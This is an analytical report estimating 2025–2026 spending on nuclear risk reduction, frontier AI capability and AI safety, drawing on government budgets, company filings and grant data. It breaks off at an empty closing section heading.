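The Pentagon's main contribution is Cooperative Threat Reduction, a program that began by securing and destroying weapons material in the former Soviet Union and now works with partner governments around the world. It received $283 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Pentagon's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*. The request for 2027 is $221 million, a cut of 22%. A separate counterproliferation program received $7 million in 2026.

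Only part of the $283 million goes to reducing nuclear risk. The program also secures dangerous germs and chemical weapons, and the Department of War gives one total for all of it. Counting the full amount therefore overstates spending on nuclear risk reduction. It is still a better choice for a middle count than leaving the program out, which would understate that spending, as long as readers know that the nuclear part could be much smaller.

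The proposed cut to this program is larger than the small increase for the Department of Energy's account, so if Congress accepts both requests, the two departments' combined spending will fall from about $2,657 million to $2,617 million.

The State Department's share is harder to find. The president's fiscal 2026 budget, published on govinfo, combines arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament with the department's other specialist bureaus and general administration in one $630 million line. The department's diplomats negotiate treaties and represent the country at international agencies, which costs little beyond salaries and travel. If, for illustration, a tenth of the line went to arms control and nonproliferation, that would be $63 million, or 2% of the middle count below. The amount would have to be several times larger to change that count much.

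The department also has a grants account for nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining and related programs, and its total is unusable for the same reason. The account includes $95 million for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a record of how the White House budget office releases money to agencies. At least part of that money is risk reduction spending, but it is left out here to avoid counting it twice, since it also appears in the IAEA's own budget.

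### Inspectors and sensors

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to build them. This system of inspections and accounting is known as safeguards. The agency also promotes nuclear power, cancer treatment and better crops, so only its verification budget should be counted here. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Nuclear verification receives €171.4 million of this, or about $192 million, so using the full budget would overstate verification spending by a factor of 2.6.

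Part of the agency's €94.6 million for management and administration also supports the inspectors. Dividing it among the other programs in proportion to their budgets would add about €47 million to the cost of verification. Leaving out the IAEA's overhead is consistent with the Congressional Budget Office's arsenal projection, which leaves out general military overhead.

The agency's regular budget leaves a further €51.3 million of planned verification work, including equipment and buildings, "unfunded," which means that it depends on voluntary contributions. Including this work and a small amount for capital from the regular budget, the verification program comes to €223.7 million, or $251 million. Nuclear security, the program that helps states protect material from theft and sabotage, depends far more on donors. It gets €7.3 million from the regular budget and needs €43 million, 85% of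 its planned cost, from voluntary contributions.

Double counting is most likely here. The State Department's $95 million probably pays for some of the "unfunded" work, as well as activities unrelated to weapons, such as medical projects. Counting the IAEA's plans in full and leaving out the State Department's contribution avoids counting that money twice. Some overlap may remain with spending by the Department of Energy, which develops equipment and methods for the inspectors. It is probably small, because the department uses its own laboratories for much of this kind of work. Its global material security program, for example, spends over 95% of its money through national laboratories and US businesses.

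An agency also may not receive all the money in its budget. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general told its board that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half of the member states had not yet paid their dues, including those with the largest bills, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The United States and China together account for 45% of the budget and have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In October, Stricker wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) that Washington was restricting money for two international verification agencies.

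Inflation reduces the agency's real spending over several years, while late payment alone does not if the money eventually arrives. Member states held the 2026 budget at its 2025 level and declined the usual adjustment for rising prices, which would have been 3.8%. The planned figures are therefore best read as an upper limit on the resources inspectors will have.

The second Vienna agency, the preparatory commission known as the CTBTO, prepares to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. It has a network of monitoring stations that can detect distant tests. The CTBTO's *The Organization* gives the agency's 2026 budget as $139.3 million, mainly from assessed contributions by member states. The whole budget counts because the agency exists to verify the treaty. Like the first agency's, its budget is frozen in cash terms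 for 2026 and 2027, and the European Union has raised concerns about how the freeze will affect upkeep of the monitoring stations.

The two agencies' planned verification budgets total about $390 million, of which roughly $57 million depends on donors. The IAEA's nuclear security work adds $56 million.

### Other governments and private foundations

Governments other than the United States pay dues and make donations to the Vienna agencies, and those sums are already included in the agencies' budgets. They also run national risk reduction programs, whose cost is missing here. Some of these programs overlap with American ones, because the Department of Energy accepts money from like-minded countries to carry out security projects abroad. A complete world total would have to count those payments only once.

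The count therefore overstates the American share of spending. U.S. national programs make up 85% of the middle count in the table below, compared with 58% of world arsenal spending in ICAN's estimate. If American risk reduction programs were also 58% of all national programs, other governments would be spending about $1.9 billion a year, and the middle count would rise from $3.1 billion to $5.1 billion. Nothing in the budgets above supports that assumption, and it ignores countries without nuclear weapons, which also pay for this work. The calculation only gives a sense of how much spending the count could be missing.

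This report uses 80,000 Hours' estimate of about $30 million a year for private spending. Foundations pay for research, advocacy and unofficial contacts between experts in rival countries. If the true amount were three times as high, the middle count would rise by only 2%, and the narrow count, which is much smaller, by about 8%.

Foundation funding hardly affects the ratio of all arsenal spending to all risk reduction spending. But a donor deciding where to give may care most about total private funding, because foundations can support people who criticize government policy, which government agencies are unlikely to do.

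### The Carnegie account of fiscal 2008

Schwartz and Choubey's 2009 study for the Carnegie Endowment is still a useful check on this method because they searched for nuclear spending throughout the US government instead of starting from a few well-known programs. They found money in places the count above leaves out. They concluded that nuclear weapons and related programs made up at least 8.5% of the FBI's budget and 1.7% of the Department of Homeland Security's, as well as 67% of the Department of Energy's.

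Their total for fiscal 2008 was more than $52 billion, in five categories:

| Category | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Operating, sustaining and upgrading the arsenal | 56% |
| Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and technology | 10% |
| Preparing for the consequences of a nuclear or radiological attack | 1.3% |
| Missile defense; environmental and health costs of past weapons work (two categories) | About 33% together |

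The often-quoted 10% is a share of a total that includes missile defense and the cleanup of old weapons sites. Prevention received about 15% of the combined spending on the arsenal and prevention.

In dollars, 10% is about $5.2 billion, roughly twice what the Department of Energy and the Pentagon have for the comparable programs in 2026, even before adjusting for inflation. Some of the difference may reflect a real decline since 2008, but the two totals can't be used to measure it, because the study covered more agencies and had different boundaries. The study also counted preparation for an attack separately, at $700 million, whereas the Department of Energy's account now combines prevention with $531 million for counterterrorism and incident response. Without that $531 million, the two departments' current spending would be about $2.1 billion.

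The study omits classified weapons programs and nuclear-related intelligence, and Schwartz called its total "a floor, not a ceiling," the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in *U.S. Spending on Nuclear Weapons Exceeds $52 Billion*. Omitting intelligence is a problem because much of it probably serves both nuclear forces and risk reduction. Knowing where another country keeps its missiles helps a military target them and helps a government check compliance with a treaty. Schwartz and Choubey asked the government for better measures of this spending and for a yearly, partly classified account of all nuclear costs.

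Schwartz also took the gap to suggest that the government cared far more about preserving nuclear forces than about preventing proliferation. That may be true, but the figures alone do not establish it. A submarine costs much more than an inspection team, so a government that cared equally about both aims could still spend very different amounts on them.

Excluding missile defense was a sound choice, although supporters could call it risk reduction because an interceptor might save a city. Missile defense falls outside the definition of risk reduction used here, and much of the money also pays for defense against conventional missiles. Counting it would make the denominator more than ten times as large, leaving everything else as less than a tenth of the total. The choice has since become more important. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the request for missile defense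 and related programs at $43.3 billion for fiscal 2026 and $85.8 billion for 2027.

The Congressional Budget Office later put spending on threat reduction and arms control at $3.2 billion for 2014, which is closer to the current American total than Carnegie's figure is. This is consistent with the idea that much of the difference between Carnegie's figure and the current total comes from the range of agencies each covers.

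### Three counts

The table sorts the spending by purpose. The narrow count includes only three budget lines from the Department of Energy: monitoring and verification, the removal of nuclear material, and the detection of smuggling. It excludes international nuclear security, which would otherwise belong, because the department combines it with help for US reactor exporters. The middle count adds the rest of the account and the Pentagon's programs.

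The broad count also includes protective work funded through the weapons budget. The Congressional Research Service lists $1,245 million for physical security at the NNSA's sites and $449 million for the secure transport of warheads and nuclear material. Dismantling retired warheads costs another $82 million, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

| Item, 2026 | Millions of dollars |
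|---|---|
| Department of Energy: monitoring and verification | 103 |
| Department of Energy: removing nuclear material | 38 |
| Department of Energy: detecting smuggling | 181 |
| IAEA: verification, including donor-funded plans | 251 |
| IAEA: nuclear security, including donor-funded plans | 56 |
| CTBTO | 139 |
| Private foundations | 30 |
| **Narrow count** | **798** |
| Rest of the US nonproliferation account | 2,045 |
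| Pentagon: Cooperative Threat Reduction | 283 |
| Pentagon: counterproliferation program | 7 |
| **Middle count** | **3,133** |
| Security at US warhead laboratories and factories | 1,245 |
| Secure transport of warheads and material | 449 |
| Dismantling retired US warheads | 82 |
| **Broad count** | **4,909** |

The narrow count would fall to about $690 million if no donor paid for the IAEA's "unfunded" plans. The middle count depends on what a reader regards as nuclear risk, and would fall to $2.3 billion without radiological security, the explosion sensors and all of Cooperative Threat Reduction.

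The broad count is the least complete of the three counts. It adds three items to the middle count, all of them American, and omits the Pentagon's guards at missile and bomber bases as well as the locks and other safety features inside warheads. Anyone using the broad count must also subtract the added items from arsenal spending, except for dismantlement when the arsenal figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office, whose projection never included that cost.

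80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend something like $10 billion a year on nuclear risk. That is three times the middle count, and national programs missing from that count seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. Its reduced figure of $1 billion, for work on large-scale nuclear war, is close to the narrow count, but mostly by coincidence, because more than half of the money in the narrow count goes to IAEA inspections, securing nuclear material and pursuing smugglers, which mainly address the spread of weapons and nuclear terrorism.

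## Counting what is invested in making frontier AI more capable

Capability investment in 2025 came to about $410 billion, $47 billion or $9 billion, depending on what one counts. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had about $410 billion of capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, spent about $47 billion running their companies. OpenAI's computing power for research and training cost about $9 billion.

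| Total | 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $410 billion | Up to $740 billion planned for 2026 |
| Full cost of OpenAI and Anthropic | $47 billion | $38 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI's computing for research and training | $9 billion (projected) | Perhaps $28 billion in 2026, if its share of computing costs has not changed |

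These totals partly overlap. A developer's full cost includes research and training, and much of the full cost is rent for data centers that the big four technology companies build. But it also includes salaries, which are not capital expenditure, and rent paid to other cloud companies.

### Capital expenditure by the big technology companies

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The total is $740 billion, 80% more than the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for the same four companies in 2025. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion, which would bring the total to $828 billion. Several of these figures are the top of a range, so actual spending could be lower.

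Some of the money has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. A bigger problem for a spending ratio is that most AI computing power does not go to frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

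For example, OpenAI disclosed that its data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but some were not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in use and OpenAI had 11% of them; if it takes six, about 12 million were in use and OpenAI had 14%. The estimates for Google and Meta are much rougher. Google has said about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

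If "less than half" of the $740 billion goes to frontier AI, the upper limit is about $370 billion. This estimate is rough because it applies a share of the chips in use in 2025 to purchases in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. The $740 billion also leaves out other companies that build data centers. Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure by all companies to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026.

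### The full cost of the developers

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16,956 million and an operating loss of $567 million, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Both figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the updated prospectus for its sale of shares. An operating loss is the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue, so Anthropic's operating costs were $17.5 billion.

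Computing and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion of this and staff for $1.7 billion, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). About half of the computing was on short-term contracts, which cost Anthropic significantly more than long-term ones. So part of the rise in its costs reflects higher prices rather than more computing power.

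Using Anthropic's net loss instead of its operating loss would badly inflate the figure. The net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, and adding that to revenue would put costs above $40 billion. Most of the loss was an accounting charge, not spending on chips or research. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and their value rose along with the company's, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes the net loss largely to computing, but this cannot be right, because the whole computing bill was less than half the net loss.

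An adjusted loss has the opposite problem, because it leaves out some real costs. Anthropic reports an adjusted operating profit equal to 15% of revenue, which implies costs of $14.4 billion. That figure excludes $1.1 billion in stock-based pay and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Stock-based pay belongs in capability investment because it compensates researchers, but the donation charges don't belong there. Excluding only the donation charges would put Anthropic's costs at $15.5 billion, arguably the best figure for a spending ratio.

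For OpenAI, only an adjusted figure is available for the third quarter. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs were at least $20.9 billion. If stock-based pay adds 8%, as it does at Anthropic, total costs were about $22.5 billion.

Full-year figures for 2025 are easier to compare with annual arsenal spending. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, for costs of $34 billion. The figures come from a leaked financial statement that the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an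 operating loss of more than $8 billion. Anthropic's costs were therefore almost $13 billion, and the two companies' combined costs were about $47 billion.

Costs have risen so fast since then that the choice of year matters almost as much as the choice of total. Anthropic spent $17.0 billion in the first half of 2026, calculated from the revenue and operating loss in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and slightly more than that in the third quarter alone. At the third-quarter rate, the two companies together would spend $154 billion in a year, more than three times their 2025 total. Arsenal budgets change far more slowly, so a ratio of 2025 arsenal figures to late 2026 AI figures would be misleading.

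The total for OpenAI and Anthropic leaves out the laboratories inside Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose costs are mixed with their parent companies' costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all five developers together had roughly 40%. If costs are proportional to computing power, the five spent a little over twice as much as the two, or roughly $100 billion in 2025. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work, so the $100 billion could easily be wrong by a third.

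Some of the cost of running frontier models also appears in other companies' accounts. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own machines. Epoch AI thinks including such arrangements might raise OpenAI's computing total by 25%, and by 50% at most.

### Research and training

A developer's total costs include serving customers, which does not in itself make a model more capable. Research and training costs are hard to separate out because companies rarely publish the split. Anthropic reported $11.6 billion in combined computing and staff costs for the third quarter, but that figure also includes serving customers, so it is only a rough upper limit on research and training spending.

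Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for final training runs, which produce the models that the company releases. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Developing a model can therefore cost ten times as much as its final training run, the figure that news reports often give as the model's cost.

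Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a final training run from the number of arithmetic operations it needed:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

For most of the Chinese models they studied, they assumed a chip with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, running at 15% to 35% of that speed in the main phase of training and renting for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% of top speed and $2 an hour, an illustrative run of 10^26 operations, the size used earlier to define frontier AI, would cost about $225 million. Across the full assumed ranges, the cost runs from $120 million to $560 million, so it is uncertain even for a well-documented run.

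Epoch AI projects that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. Media reports put the company's total computing bill that year at $16 billion, so research and development took about 56% of it. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If research and development took the same share, it would come to $28 billion, but this may be too high because serving a growing number of customers could take a larger part of the bill. These amounts exclude researchers' pay.

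### Counting a data center once

Adding developers' costs to the capital expenditure of the big technology companies would count many data centers twice. If a cloud company builds a data center for $10 billion and a developer rents it for $3 billion a year for five years, the developer pays $15 billion. That rent covers the $10 billion construction cost, plus $5 billion for electricity, staff, interest and profit. Adding the construction cost to the rent would therefore give a total of $25 billion instead of $15 billion.

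This overlap is large. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in 2025 costs went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, and a draft of its prospectus listed $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The capital expenditure total includes spending by all three suppliers.

The overlap within a single year is harder to calculate because data centers are built before they are rented. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for computing power, mostly at a data center called Colossus 1. Colossus 1 was already running in 2025, so its construction cost belongs to earlier years, while the rent appears in Anthropic's accounts for 2026. Subtracting a year's rent from the same year's capital expenditure would therefore not remove the double count accurately. Using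 only one of the two totals is simpler.

The big companies' totals omit some equipment. In a $63 billion deal, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Deliveries start in 2027. The chips will count toward Anthropic's costs as it pays for them, but not toward the capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft.

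### Commitments, plans and money spent

The largest published figures are mostly promises of future spending. A commitment is a contract to pay, while a plan is something a company can change without breaking a contract. Money counts as spent only when a company reports it in its results.

In November 2026, Anthropic had commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo describes them as running over two decades. They were almost 48 times the $18.8 billion the company spent on computing in the first nine months of 2026. About $448 billion falls before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht, which averages more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on computing at its third-quarter rate, so its spending would have to grow very fast to meet even these nearer commitments.

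Anthropic's $895 billion is not comparable to the $946 billion that the Congressional Budget Office projects for US nuclear forces. Anthropic's figure covers about twice as many years and leaves out most non-computing costs and any contracts the company has not yet signed.

Some of Anthropic's commitments are easier to cancel than others. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites reports that an earlier version of the prospectus listed $518 billion of computing that Anthropic largely could not cancel. But either side can end the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛* (龙), a Chinese article on Anthropic's computing contracts. In October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Most of the money for these commitments must therefore come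 from future customers or investors.

Planned spending is an even looser measure. OpenAI expected in August 2026 to spend about $750 billion on computing before 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion. Anthropic told investors in December 2025 that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers before 2029, and by autumn 2026 it had signed contracts worth several times that. These plans have grown so far, but a fall in demand or trouble getting electricity could reverse that. The $740 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 is also a plan, but a much firmer one, because the companies gave the figure with only two months of the year left.

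### Chinese developers and government programs

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research computing costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Their combined spending was about 7% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. This leaves out some of the equipment Z.ai owns and all spending by much larger companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, so China's total must be considerably higher.

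Spending may also understate what these companies achieve. A developer behind the frontier can learn from its rivals which ideas work and skip some experiments. If these companies do this, final training runs should take a larger share of their research computing. Denain and Wu found a share of 23% at MiniMax, compared with 10% at OpenAI, which is consistent with this explanation. However, Z.ai's share was only 12%, too close to OpenAI's to support it, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

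None of the three totals includes public programs that build computing centers or fund AI research, so that spending would have to be added separately. Government payments to AI companies as customers should not be added, because the developers' costs already include the work those payments buy.

### The closest matches to arsenal spending and modernization

Full developer cost is the best match for arsenal spending. Both cover building the technology, running it and paying the people who do that work. Capital expenditure leaves out electricity and salaries, and it includes data centers for ordinary cloud customers. Using all of it would be like counting the full price of bombers that also carry conventional weapons as nuclear spending.

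Full developer cost is an imperfect match for nuclear weapons spending because the timing differs. Governments pay for a submarine while it is being built, whereas a developer that rents a data center spreads the cost over years. When construction is growing quickly, as it is now, full developer cost lags behind what the industry is building. Capital expenditure reflects this construction sooner, so it is useful as an upper limit. Developers' costs also include their own safety work, which has to be subtracted under the broad count.

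Spending on research and training best matches spending on modernization, because it produces new models to replace old ones. But modernization also includes new weapons factories, and their nearest equivalent in AI is new data centers. OpenAI's research spending includes rent for the data centers it uses for research, but not spending on the new ones it needs to serve customers, so the research total is somewhat too narrow.

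The two smaller categories also make up different shares of their totals. Modernization is 56% of planned US nuclear costs over ten years. Research and training also took 56% of OpenAI's computing bill in 2025, but only 26% of its full cost, or somewhat more with researchers' pay included. Counting only research computing instead of full cost would therefore cut an AI ratio by about three-quarters, while counting only modernization would cut a nuclear ratio by a little under half.

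## Counting what is spent on AI safety

AI safety spending in 2026 is probably between $1.5 billion and $5.2 billion on the middle count, which covers work whose main purpose is to reduce risk. The range is wide because frontier AI developers, which may well spend more on safety than anyone else, don't publish their safety budgets. Grants from philanthropic funders are much easier to count.

### Where borderline work belongs

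Much of the work that developers call safety also helps them sell products. If a company that cared only about sales would do the work anyway, that work belongs in the broad count at most.

| Work | Count | Closest nuclear item |
|---|---|---|
| Research on detecting deception or controlling a misaligned model | Narrow | Methods for verifying warhead limits |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Middle | Sensors that detect secret tests but also serve the military |
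| Investigating and stopping dangerous misuse | Middle | Nuclear emergency teams |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and filters that block them | Broad | Locks on warheads |
| Protecting a model's weights from theft | Broad | Guards at warhead factories |
| Moderating content | Broad, for serious harms only | None |
| Training a model to follow instructions | Broad, for the part that teaches limits | Missile guidance, which counts as arsenal spending |

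Training a model to follow instructions is the hardest case to classify. It reduces risk, because a powerful model that ignored instructions would be dangerous. But it also makes a chatbot worth paying for, so a company would do it even if it saw no danger. Similarly, a guidance system makes a missile go where its owner intends, and nobody calls that risk reduction. A count of safety spending should include only the part of the training that teaches a model what it must not do.

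A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting the weights therefore reduces risk, but it also protects an expensive trade secret. On the nuclear side, spending on guards at US warhead sites is in the broad count, so spending on weight security has to go in the broad count for AI.

Content moderation covers everything from spam to help with building weapons. Most of it has little to do with the harms in the nuclear comparison, so counting all of it as safety spending would make AI safety look far better funded than it is.

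### Grants from philanthropic funders

The fullest current list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its estimates for 13 funders add up to $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals overstate AI safety grants, because some of the funders also support other causes and some of the money is counted twice when it passes through two of them.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 sum. That is what it has allocated to catastrophic risks of every kind. Its public database shows $241 million in grants from its AI fund so far this year, but the database omits some large AI grants. Manifund names three of them:

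- $160 million to an organization called Resolution
- more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research
- $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

Adding these, and counting only half of the two-year grant, brings Coefficient's AI giving to at least $446 million. The AI fund's share of Coefficient's 2025 grants gives a rough high estimate. Manifund counts $409 million in grants for that year, of which $324 million, or 79%, came from the AI fund and the rest from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Applying 79% to the $1 billion gives $790 million. This is probably too high, because the $1 billion may also include biosecurity grants from outside those two funds.

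Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, so including both its recommendations and its donors' gifts would count the same money twice. The table below counts the recommendations and has no separate line for the donors. Longview directed more than $75 million to all causes in 2025, including more than $60 million to AI safety. It gave a target of $200 million for 2026 in its hiring materials, but has since taken them down and now says only that it expects the year to be "substantially bigger."

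Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money could be counted twice. The fund recommended $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round, mostly for reducing extinction risk from AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing $34 million of this and Dustin Moskovitz $29 million. Moskovitz is also one of Coefficient's two main donors, so Coefficient's total might already include his $29 million. The low figure excludes that money and his roughly $5 million contribution to Lightcone Commons, a new grant program that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

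Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million this year across all its focus areas. These include animal welfare and the welfare of AI systems, neither of which fits a definition of AI safety based on harm caused by AI. Most of Schmidt Sciences' AI money also falls outside that definition, because it goes to beneficial uses and to advancing capabilities. It gave $10 million for AI safety in 2025 and has not published a total for 2026.

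| Funder, millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026, low | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI only | 324–351 | 446 | 790 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 60 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 34 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 20 |
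| Three smaller funds | 7 | 5 | 19 |
| **Total** | **481–508** | **710** | **1,378** |

The two 2025 figures for Coefficient come from its database and its later statement that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The table omits BlueDot Impact, a training organization that has begun making small grants, because Coefficient is one of its main backers.

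Even the low total for 2026 is about 40% above the 2025 figure. Part of the increase may be due to timing, since a funder that commits several years of money at once can inflate the total for a single year. Some of the figures will also change. The 2025 figure for Coefficient's general fund for catastrophic risks was $97 million at one point this autumn and $85 million two weeks later.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is not in the table because its AI resilience program covers more than AI safety. The program also includes defenses against biological and cyber attacks and work on AI's effects on young people, so it belongs in the middle count. In June 2026 the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for the program, and Manifund expects $250 million for the year. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients, so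 outsiders cannot tell how much of the money will go to research on making models safe.

The foundation's headline totals also combine money at different stages of giving, as nuclear budgets do. By late September it had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs, including medical research, but had paid out about $200 million.

### Government institutes and research programs

Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Office enforces rules on developers. All three also do other work, such as setting technical standards or encouraging businesses to use AI, so they belong in the middle count.

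Public money for this work started small. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American body in fiscal 2024. Neither start-up amount is a guide to a 2026 budget. The count below allows $100 million to $300 million for all public institutes and research programs together. That range is a judgment, but even tripling its upper end would raise the high figure for the middle count by only 12%.

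Some public programs pay only for safety research. AI Forge, which the US defense research agency DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. The British institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million (about $35 million).

The Alignment Project gets money from all three sources in this count. Its backers include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and none of them has published its share. The low figure for the narrow count therefore excludes the project, on the assumption that its backers' own totals already include the money.

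### Why company accounts don't show a safety budget

Companies record costs by what they bought, such as computing power or staff time, so a safety budget would require sorting those costs by purpose. This is difficult when the same researchers and chips serve both safety and capability, and reorganizations can make it harder. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice president in July 2026, as its head of safety left.

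Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't create an accounting category for safety, though it might make the company seem the most likely to publish a figure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty governs how directors make decisions.

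Outside pressure for disclosure has so far focused on matters other than safety spending. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, single out two gaps in the company's prospectus: its dealings with the cloud companies that finance and supply it, and the volume and cost of the text its models process. They note that US regulators make oil and gas producers report output and unit costs using common definitions. Safety spending would also need common definitions, because otherwise two companies could each report spending 5% on safety but count quite different work.

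Anthropic's $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations is more than all the funders in the table above expect to give this year, and the money could eventually pay for a lot of safety work. The count excludes it because the charge doesn't show how much of the money will go to AI safety. If a fifth did, that would be $400 million.

A safety budget would not show a deliberate slowdown or a delayed release. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and notes that the company will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

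### Counting people instead

Olson's remark about a single transatlantic flight, in a March 2026 column, is based on a count of staff at four AI developers. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

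The method behind the count is unpublished, and the result depends heavily on which jobs qualify. Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff could all call their work safety. The average also hides large differences between companies. xAI's team reportedly has two or three people, and OpenAI's about 200. If those numbers come from the same count, that leaves only about 170 people for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, which seems low for two companies with large safety research programs.

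*Safety Spending at Scale*, an online estimate of the whole field, puts the annual cost of a mid-level safety researcher at $300,000 to $600,000 and that of a senior one at a leading developer or university at $600,000 to $1.5 million. The 373 people would cost about $110 million a year at $300,000 each, or about $560 million at $1.5 million each.

The same estimate puts the worldwide cost of dedicated safety researchers at $550 million to $1.3 billion, for 2,000 to 3,500 people. It is a weak source, because its three categories of staff add up to 1,650 to 3,300 people, which doesn't match its total. Its cost figure also can't be added to the figures for philanthropy, because grants pay many of these researchers' salaries. Still, the estimate shows that most safety researchers probably work outside the four companies.

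Salaries leave out computing power, which is most of what a frontier developer pays for.

### Promised and measured shares of computing power

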